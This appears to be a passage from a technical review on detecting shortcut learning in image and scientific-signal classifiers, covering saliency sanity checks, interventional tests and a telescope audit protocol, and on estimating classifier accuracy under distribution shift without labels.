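Other methods look for groups of examples without needing a cue to be specified first. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) describes one that clusters examples early in training, and another based on the assumption that shortcuts are easier to learn than the intended features. OODSelect also finds such groups, but it requires hundreds of models and does not identify what the examples have in common. Any such group may consist of mislabeled examples, so checking the labels should come first.

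Influence estimates start from one test example and rank the training examples by their effect on it. A simple version follows from how training works. A training step on example z changes the network's parameters by −η∇L(z), where L is the loss and η is the size of the step. The loss on test example t therefore changes by about

−η ∇L(t) · ∇L(z).

Training on z helped the network with t if the two gradients point in similar directions, and made it worse at t if they point in opposite directions.

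*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines influence estimates with pixel maps. To test this, the researchers added a patch to training photographs so that a network might associate it with dogs. They then added the same patch to test photographs of ships, found the ten most harmful training images for each ship they examined, and checked whether the pixel maps highlighted the patch.

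An influence ranking can understate a shortcut that many training examples share. Removing one of a thousand tagged photographs changes little, because the network can still learn the same rule from the other 999. The auditor must also choose a test example that contains the shortcut.

### Does the output change when it should?

The most direct test is to change only one property of an input and compare the outputs. The auditor has to know how the change should affect the correct answer. Swapping the background or adding an irrelevant artefact should leave the answer unchanged, while removing the signal should change it to "noise".

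Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured a network's reliance on an artefact in this way. They took inputs without the artefact that the network did not assign to a class j, and added the artefact. The spurious score is the share that the network then assigned to j:

spurious score = P(answer is j with the artefact | answer is not j without it).

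If a hospital tag changes the answer to "pre-puberty" for 900 of 1,000 hand X-rays, the score is 0.9. The team counted a network as relying on an artefact if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its scores were below 0.1 for every class and artefact tested.

Any edit can change a network's output, so the auditor also needs a control, such as the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues used. Some edits alter the whole image. *Bias in the Shadows*, for example, describes a method that removes one frequency band at a time and measures the change in performance.

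Programs called counterfactual explainers, which Delzer and Bender describe, can also propose the edit. They search for a minimal change to an input that would flip the classifier's answer. If adding a faint galaxy is enough to change the answer from "bogus" to "real", the network probably depends on galaxies.

Developers of scientific classifiers can make unusually clean edits to inputs because they already have software for injecting artificial signals into data. They can place the same artificial star beside a galaxy and on empty sky, or add the same merger signal to two stretches of detector noise. But an intervention tests only the features that someone thought to change.

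### Tests of the explanation methods

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared the resulting heatmaps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

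Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which maps the regions of a network's last convolutional layer that matter for a class. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

Randomizing the classifier's weights scrambled the signs of the attributions from integrated gradients, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between input and baseline, so the shape of the input can appear in the map even when the gradient is meaningless.

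Defenders of these methods replied that the test results depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a clearly different map for a network with random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the original checks and found that randomizing the weights changed the maps from every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified.

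In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a method can find a shortcut nobody suspects, which passing these tests doesn't show. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to images in one class, and used the spurious score to confirm that the networks relied on it.

When the input contained the tag, the attribution maps highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the maps' average similarity to an ideal map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the average was also 0.46 to 0.61 for normal networks that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm. On X-rays without the tag, the maps did not clearly show that a network relied on it. Concept vectors detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them specifically, with fewer false alarms. None of the attribution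 or concept methods reliably detected the blur.

The team also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and the team told only some of them about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median answer to whether they would recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). SmoothGrad is a saliency method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

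| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Classifier with shortcut, no warning | Classifier with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty classifiers. But the median ratings are some evidence that the methods help. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores gave the faulty classifiers a median rating one point lower than the normal ones, while people without explanations gave both the same median rating.

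*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) answers that some explanations may be effective even against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. Delzer and Bender's comparison of ways to correct a classifier also supports the use of explanations. Methods based on them generally did better than the others, and the most consistent method used counterfactual explanations. However, most of the methods they compared need labels that show which examples contain the shortcut, so the results are better evidence about repairing a known fault than about discovering one.

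Recent benchmarks also plant shortcuts so that researchers know the right answer. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) adds patches to images of digits and inserts telltale words into sentences. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) adds a patch, a particular background or a colour cast to pictures of clothing. The colour cast is a useful addition because it covers the whole picture, so a heatmap can't point to one region.

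Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network will use it. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped the Waterbirds images from its evaluation because the three vision models it used did not seem to have learned the link between bird and background. Without a check such as the spurious score, an explanation method could score worse on a benchmark for correctly finding no shortcut.

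### Can a heatmap reveal a wrong answer?

Hospitals might use heatmaps to catch individual errors, on the assumption that a doctor will notice when a network has relied on the wrong part of an image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two networks trained on NIH chest X-rays. They evaluated 303,768 decisions per network at NIH, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi.

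The team measured each map's enrichment, the share of its attribution inside the chest region divided by the region's share of the image. A uniform map scores 1. They then compared enrichment with a simple measure of confidence, the distance between the network's score and its decision threshold. The table shows how well each measure separated the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its wrong ones. The values are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

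| Hospital | Enrichment of the heatmap | Distance from the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment helped identify errors only in Hanoi, and even there it helped less than confidence did. At NIH, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at a given level of confidence, so an error detector fitted there on both measures treated concentrated maps as a sign of error. The relation was reversed in Hanoi, where adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUC by 0.023. Much of the difference between the hospitals came from which diseases the network reported. Within single diseases, enrichment was nearly uninformative at both hospitals.

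The maps of both networks had passed the weight-randomisation test, so passing it guarantees little. But enrichment is a crude measure, because a map can lie entirely inside the chest and still highlight a chest tube instead of a collapsed lung. So Chapagai and colleagues give good evidence against using enrichment to catch individual errors, but they did not test whether people can find shortcuts by comparing many maps.

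### Inside a real/bogus classifier

Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues took the real/bogus network that they had trained without human labels and recorded the activations of its last hidden layer for each detection. They then used UMAP to arrange the detections in two dimensions, keeping those with similar activations close together, and looked at the cutouts in different parts of the map.

The artefacts formed recognisable groups, although they all had the same label in the training data. One group contained dark spots, typical of where the software had subtracted too much light. Another contained pairs of bright and dark spots from misaligned images, and a third contained faint detections that were hard to distinguish from the background. Faint and bright transients also occupied different areas. Most of the errors lay near the boundary between the two classes.

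This shows that the network represents different kinds of artefact, but not which differences determine its answers. The evidence is also informal, because the team chose the example cutouts by hand and picked the map's settings by how widely each setting spread the points. Distances between groups on such a map have little meaning.

The network could be using signal-to-noise ratio as a shortcut, since the ratio differs between the two training classes. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that the ratio varied without much structure across the map, especially among the artefacts, and suggest that the network relies on features the ratio doesn't capture well. The network may still use the ratio along with other features. To test this, researchers could dim an injected star without changing its surroundings and compare its score with those of artefacts that have the same ratio.

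The network receives only two cutouts, one from the reference image and one from the difference image. A second test would replace the galaxy in the reference cutout with empty sky and leave the difference cutout unchanged. If the score fell sharply, the network would be relying on galaxies. The team leaves concept-based methods to future work.

### An audit protocol for a signal classifier

The following protocol applies these methods to a telescope search.

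1. List the ways in which the signal and noise examples differ besides being signal or noise, such as brightness, distance from the nearest galaxy, position on the camera, date and processing software. Train a simple classifier on these properties alone. If it does well, a shortcut is available, though the network may not use it.
2. Compare error rates where a property and the label disagree, for instance on artefacts near galaxies and real objects against empty sky. Collect or simulate examples for any combination that is missing.
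3. Cluster the attribution maps and activations separately for each class. Show samples from every cluster, including the smallest, to someone who knows the instrument, and add any suspicious feature to the list.
4. Edit inputs to test each feature on the list. Move the same artificial star to different surroundings, remove it, and add known artefacts to both signal and noise examples. Make a control edit of the same size each time. Record the average change in score and the share of inputs that cross the detection threshold.
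5. Test the audit itself. Train another copy of the network with a planted artefact, confirm with the spurious score that it relies on the artefact, and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what was planted. If the auditor can't find the artefact, a clean result for the real network is weak evidence.
6. Repeat the edits on copies trained with different random seeds, which may rely on different features. After removing a shortcut from the training data, retrain and repeat the audit, because the network may have switched to another one.

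In a gravitational-wave search, the threshold depends on very rare noise events, which a few hundred edited noise examples are unlikely to include. Auditors should therefore also examine the highest-scoring noise events one by one. For each event, they could replace the data from one detector with ordinary noise. If the score hardly changes, it doesn't depend on whether both detectors recorded the event.

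## Can accuracy on new inputs be estimated without labels?

An audit can show that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but not how many of its answers on a new survey are wrong. Counting those errors requires labels, which in many fields come late or not at all. Radar operators often can't confirm in time whether an echo came from a real target, as Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. Unlabelled inputs are plentiful, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from them alone.

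### The same inputs can carry different labels

Let p′(x) be the share of new inputs that look like x, and let p′(y|x) be the probability that such an input has the label y. The accuracy of a classifier f on the new data is then

accuracy = Σ p′(x) × p′(f(x)|x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Unlabelled data reveal the first factor but not the second. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that nobody can recover the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless some further assumption leaves only one possible p′(y|x). If two versions remain possible, a classifier that always picks a label to which the first version gives more probability than the second will be more accurate under the first. The inputs are the same either way.

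Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, but a simpler example also shows it. Suppose half of the labelled examples are signals and half are noise, and that 80% of the signals and 10% of the noise examples are bright. A classifier that labels bright inputs as signals and the rest as noise has a held-out accuracy of 85%. In the new data, the share of bright inputs falls from 45% to 17%, and two explanations fit these inputs exactly.

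| What changed | Share of signals | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright inputs became rarer, but a bright input is as likely to be a signal as before | 30% | 83% | 89% | 50% |
| Signals became rarer, but signals and noise look the same as before | 10% | 89% | 47% | 80% |

The first explanation is covariate shift and the second is label shift. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under one will be wrong under the other, so every estimator depends on an assumption about what stayed the same between the training data and the new inputs.

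### Reweighting the old test

Under covariate shift, old labelled examples can stand in for new ones. Importance weighting counts each held-out example more or less heavily according to how common inputs of its kind have become. Let p(x) be the share of old inputs that look like x, and c(x) the probability that the classifier is right about x. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives

Σ p′(x) c(x) = Σ p(x) × [p′(x)/p(x)] × c(x).

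The right-hand side is an average over the old data in which each example has the weight p′(x)/p(x).

For example, a classifier might be right about 98% of detections from dark nights and 80% of those from moonlit nights. If 80% of the held-out examples come from dark nights, its held-out accuracy is 94.4%. If 30% of the new detections come from dark nights, the weights are 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for dark nights and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for moonlit ones, and the estimate falls to 85.4%. The estimate is also less precise than the original score, because 1,000 held-out examples with these weights have an effective sample size of about 390 by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw².

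The method fails where the old data have no examples, because p(x) is zero there and the weight requires dividing by it. For instance, none of the KMTNet training images came from nights with strong moonlight. If a tenth of the new inputs come from conditions absent from the held-out set, and the weighted estimate for the other nine tenths is 85.4%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76.9% to 86.9%. Averaging over only the available examples would not reveal that this tenth is missing.

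No two telescope images are identical, so developers can't count how often each one occurs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes estimating the weights from slices of the data that capture the changes relevant to the model's errors. It also warns that research on performance estimation has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from, but in practice a change of population and a fault in the data can occur together. A faulty camera can make p′(y|x) differ from p(y|x), which reweighting old examples can't correct.

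Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead. If r is the recall, f the false-positive rate and q the share of new inputs that the classifier calls signals, then the share of true signals is

π = (q − f) / (r − f).

If a classifier with 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate labels 5% of inputs as signals, then about 3.1% of the inputs are signals and its precision is about 61%. This estimate is unreliable when signals are very rare. If one input in a thousand is a signal, the classifier labels 2.096% of inputs as signals, compared with 2% if there were none. A rise in the false-positive rate from 2% to 2.1% would produce almost the same increase.

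### Using the classifier's own confidence

A classifier's average confidence on the new inputs is the simplest estimate of its accuracy there. The estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the new data, but classifiers often become miscalibrated after a shift, as the blood-cell probes did. A variant, difference of confidences, subtracts the drop in average confidence from held-out accuracy. If held-out accuracy is 95% and average confidence falls from 97% to 90%, the estimate is 88%. This corrects for overconfidence that is equally large on old and new data, but not for overconfidence that grows with the shift.

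Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which works in three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on held-out examples.
2. Find the confidence threshold below which the share of held-out inputs equals that error rate.
3. Count the share of new inputs below the same threshold, and take it as the new error rate.

If the held-out error is 5%, the threshold is the confidence level below which 5% of held-out inputs fall. If 18% of the new inputs fall below it, the predicted accuracy is 82%.

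The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong. Some are right answers given with low confidence, and some errors lie above the threshold. The two shares match on the held-out data by construction, so the estimate is correct there. It is correct on the new data only if

P(right and below the threshold) = P(wrong and above the threshold)

still holds. Uniform overconfidence does no harm, because it moves the threshold along with the scores. The damage comes from new kinds of error made with high confidence. In the example, suppose the two sides would have balanced, except that a tenth of the new inputs are an unknown kind of glitch that the classifier confidently calls a signal. True accuracy is then 72%, not 82%. This is a realistic danger, since Gravity Spy's old network confidently gave all 400 examples of Fast Scattering the same wrong label.

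A shortcut can make the estimate too high in the same way. In the two-feature model, the classifier with weights (1, 1) fell from 92% accuracy on held-out data to 50% on new data. If it turns its scores into probabilities that are perfectly calibrated on held-out data, its average confidence on the new data is about 83%, and the threshold method predicts an accuracy of about 79%. Both estimates are below 92%, but they are far above the actual accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

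Garg and colleagues prove that the threshold method can handle some shortcuts. In their model, one feature separates the classes perfectly, and a shortcut agrees with the label more or less often in the new data than in the training data. Errors and low-confidence answers then rise and fall together, because both occur when the two features conflict. But if the new data lack the clearest values of the reliable feature, the method can overestimate accuracy.

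Their experiments show a similar divide. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on held-out data. "Disagreement" estimates the error rate as how often two networks, trained with different random elements, give different answers. In the last two rows, the classes were broad categories of object, and the new images contained either kinds of object seen in training or kinds left out of it.

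| New data | Average confidence | Importance weights | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Rebuilt ImageNet tests | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Non-living objects, familiar kinds | 16.1 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Non-living objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method was the best in every row, but its accuracy estimates were still off by 18 points on average when the old classes included new kinds of object. The same kind of change occurs in a signal search whenever new glitches appear.

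### Agreement between networks

Baek and colleagues found that agreement between networks can often be used to estimate the slope and offset of the accuracy line without labelled new data. Two networks agree on an input if they predict the same class, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires no labels. When many neural networks' accuracies on held-out and new data fell near a line on the probit scale, the agreement rates of pairs of those networks did too, with almost the same slope and offset.

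The basic algorithm runs as follows:

1. Measure the held-out accuracy of each of several networks.
2. For every pair of networks, measure how often they agree on held-out inputs and on new inputs.
3. Convert the agreement rates to the probit scale and fit a line with slope a and offset b.
4. Predict each network's accuracy on new data as Φ(a × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + b).

On one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an offset of −0.205. For a network with 95% held-out accuracy, it predicts a probit value of 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%. The difference was larger on a second rebuilt test, where the agreement line predicts 87.6% for the same network and the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

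A refined version also uses each pair's own agreement on the new inputs. On the probit scale, it sets the pair's average accuracy on new data equal to

Φ⁻¹(new agreement) + a × (average Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(held-out agreement)).

Each pair of networks gives one such equation, and least squares finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations. This requires at least three networks. The next table gives the average errors, in percentage points, of the refined version, the confidence threshold, and raw agreement, which uses the agreement rate itself as the accuracy estimate.

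| New data | Agreement line | Confidence threshold | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, first version | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, second version | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Tissue from another hospital (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Photographs from other camera traps | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

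The method did worst on the last two datasets, where accuracies do not fall close to a line. Their agreement rates were just as scattered (R² of 0.23 and 0.42), so a developer could have seen without labels that the estimates might be unreliable. The other estimators have no comparable check. The method also does not require a large collection of networks. When it used copies of one network saved during training, its estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2.

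Nobody has explained why agreement and accuracy should follow the same line. Baek and colleagues found matching slopes and offsets only for neural networks, not for random forests, nearest neighbours or other older methods. The match is therefore an empirical pattern that may not hold under a new distribution shift.

Zang and colleagues note that networks with the same design and training data may make the same mistakes after a shift, and disagreement between the networks can't reveal those mistakes. The KMTNet networks trained on near-galaxy injections are an extreme case. They recognised an average of 0.6% of the ambiguous asteroids, so pairs of them must have agreed on about 99% of those images on average, nearly always on the wrong answer.

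### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer estimators also use how a classifier spreads its predictions over the classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared how well 12 label-free measures ranked many models on a single unlabelled dataset. One was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predicted probabilities, which is high when predictions are confident and spread across all the classes. The table gives rank correlations with true accuracy.

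| Measure | ImageNet-V2 | Camelyon17 | Average over three groups of datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.994 | 0.111 | 0.760 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.939 | 0.772 | 0.883 |

The threshold method estimated accuracy almost perfectly on a rebuilt version of the original test set but was nearly useless on tissue images from another hospital. The nuclear norm was more dependable, but it has to be converted into an accuracy. Deng and colleagues did this by fitting a line between the two on artificially corrupted images with known labels, and they found that several real datasets lay close to that line.

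That step assumes the real shift behaves like the artificial ones. Garg and colleagues had tested the same idea with difference of confidences. Fitting a line on images of familiar kinds of object reduced that method's average error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points. The threshold method still did better, with an error of 10.2 points and no fitting.

Unequal class sizes also make some measures unreliable. In Deng and colleagues' tests, this happened to measures that reward predictions spread evenly across classes when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence and difference of confidences still tracked accuracy. The tests went no lower than a ratio of 0.1, but a signal search may have a ratio of 0.001.

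Other estimators depend more directly on the class proportions. They use optimal transport, which measures how much probability must be moved to turn the classifier's outputs into a reference distribution of labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that one such method uses the training labels as its reference, assuming that the new data have about the same class proportions. Zang and colleagues use the same reference in their radar method and report better estimates than earlier methods on measured data. But suppose a flawless classifier is trained on equal numbers of signal and noise examples, then applied to data with one signal per thousand examples. Matching its outputs to the training proportions would mean moving 49.9% of the probability, so the method would estimate an error rate of about 50%.

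Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, calibrate each class separately to handle classes of unequal size. A network trained mostly on one class tends to be overconfident about that class and underconfident about rare ones, and applying a single correction to all classes can widen the gap between them. They tested their tool, MOVAL, in 6,572 settings across six tasks and report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification. They fit the corrections on data from before the shift, so the method still assumes that each class's calibration stays the same on the new data.

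MOVAL also estimates precision and recall, which matter more than accuracy in a search. With calibrated probabilities, precision is the average probability of "signal" among the claimed signals, and recall is the sum of those probabilities divided by the sum over all inputs. When signals are rare, small errors in the probabilities can greatly change the sum over all inputs. If a million inputs contain 1,000 signals and the probabilities are too high by 0.001 on average, that sum doubles to about 2,000, and a recall of 98% would be estimated as 49%.

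### Unfamiliar is not the same as misclassified

Many developers use a detector of unfamiliar inputs as a safeguard. It scores how unlike the training data each input appears, usually from the classifier's confidence or activations, and flags inputs whose scores pass a threshold. The detector doesn't measure how often the classifier is right.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained networks on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, then tested four of them on other images. An outlier detector flagged 48% to 92% of clean simulated images, yet the networks classified 91% to 99% of the clean images correctly. The detector flagged fewer of the real radar images (16% to 32%), but the networks were less accurate on them (69% to 87%). Someone estimating accuracy from the share of images flagged would have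 wrongly expected the networks to do better on the real images.

Higher held-out accuracy doesn't reliably improve detection of unfamiliar inputs either. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks of the same design, trained on ImageNet in different ways, using unfamiliar images from eight datasets. Across all the networks, the rank correlation between held-out accuracy and detection was 0.04, but the trend differed by accuracy level. Among networks up to the accuracy of the original version (76.2%), detection improved with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that level it declined slightly, with a correlation of −0.08.

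The decline is too weak to treat higher accuracy as harmful, but it is evidence against the common belief that a more accurate network is automatically a better detector. Most of the less accurate networks had adversarial training, so the initial rise may be due more to that method than to accuracy in general. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods, such as blending images, that raise accuracy but make the activations for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

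Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the more basic objection that two families of detectors measure something other than whether an input comes from a different source. One measures whether an input's activations are far from those of the training data, and the other measures whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose. A classifier can be unsure about a faint but ordinary signal, and an unknown glitch may have exactly the features the classifier uses to recognise signals.

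Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could flag dogs as unfamiliar. Its AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance, because training hadn't required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats. They also trained a linear classifier directly on the activations of images labelled as familiar or unfamiliar. It still couldn't fully separate the harder datasets, so some of the necessary information was missing or not accessible to a linear rule. Their argument applies to classifiers trained only on the known classes, and doesn't show that dogs and cats are hard to tell apart in general.

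Wrong training labels can make the confusion worse. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested methods designed to train accurate networks despite label errors. With half of the training labels randomised on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, two methods reached accuracies of 75.6% and 75.5%, but their AUCs for detecting very different images were 0.60 and 0.73. Familiar images that the networks misclassified with low confidence scored much like unfamiliar images, so a detector couldn't tell the two apart.

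The evidence is preliminary because each result comes from a single training run. Results with real label errors were mixed. On one collection of food photographs, the most accurate method was also the best detector, and accuracy and detection performance were positively correlated across the whole benchmark.

### What 200 labels can do

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the straightforward way to measure accuracy on new data is to label some of it. They reject this as too slow and expensive, especially when the data keep changing, but a useful sample can be small. For 200 inputs drawn at random, the 95% margin of error by the usual approximation is

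1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/200),

where a is the true accuracy. The margin is largest at a = 50%, where it is 6.9 percentage points. At 90% it is 4.2 points.

The tables above give average errors, not 95% margins, so they should be compared with the labelled sample's average error, which is about 2.8 points at 50% accuracy and 1.7 points at 90%. The best estimators had smaller errors than this on some rebuilt test sets and on satellite images, but larger errors on Camelyon17 and much larger ones on new kinds of object. Using a labelled sample also requires no assumption about the shift, only that the sample is random and the labels are correct.

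A small labelled sample can also be used to correct an estimate based on confidence scores. Suppose average confidence is 93% on 10,000 new inputs. In a random 200 of them, it is 92.5%, but labelling shows that only 84% of the answers are right. The classifier is overconfident by 8.5 points in the sample, and subtracting this from 93% gives a corrected estimate of 84.5%. The correction removes the bias whatever the shift, and the result is more precise than the labelled sample alone if confidence helps to predict which answers are right. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) presents a method for evaluating several classifiers with both kinds of data.

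Label-free estimates can still save work in monitoring. Zang and colleagues propose using them to decide when a radar detector needs retraining. A team could run one every night and label a fresh sample when the estimate drops. A steady estimate would not prove that nothing had changed, so the team would also need to label some inputs on a fixed schedule.

If one input in a thousand is a signal, a random sample of 200 inputs has an 82% chance of containing none. To measure precision, a team searching for such rare signals should instead label 200 of the inputs the classifier flagged as signals. If ten are real, the 95% interval for precision is about 2% to 9%.

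Recall is harder to estimate because the missed signals are hidden among the rejected inputs. In a million inputs with 1,000 signals, the classifier with 98% recall and a 2% false-positive rate misses 20 signals and rejects about 979,000 inputs. The team could label 100 of the 1,000 highest-scoring rejects and 100 of the rest, then weight each by the number of inputs it represents. These weights are exact because the team chose the sampling rates. But a single missed signal found among the lower-scoring rejects would count as almost 9,800 misses, when the true total is 20, so the estimate would be nearly useless. Injecting simulated signals into the new noise gives a much more precise figure, though only for signals that resemble the simulated ones.
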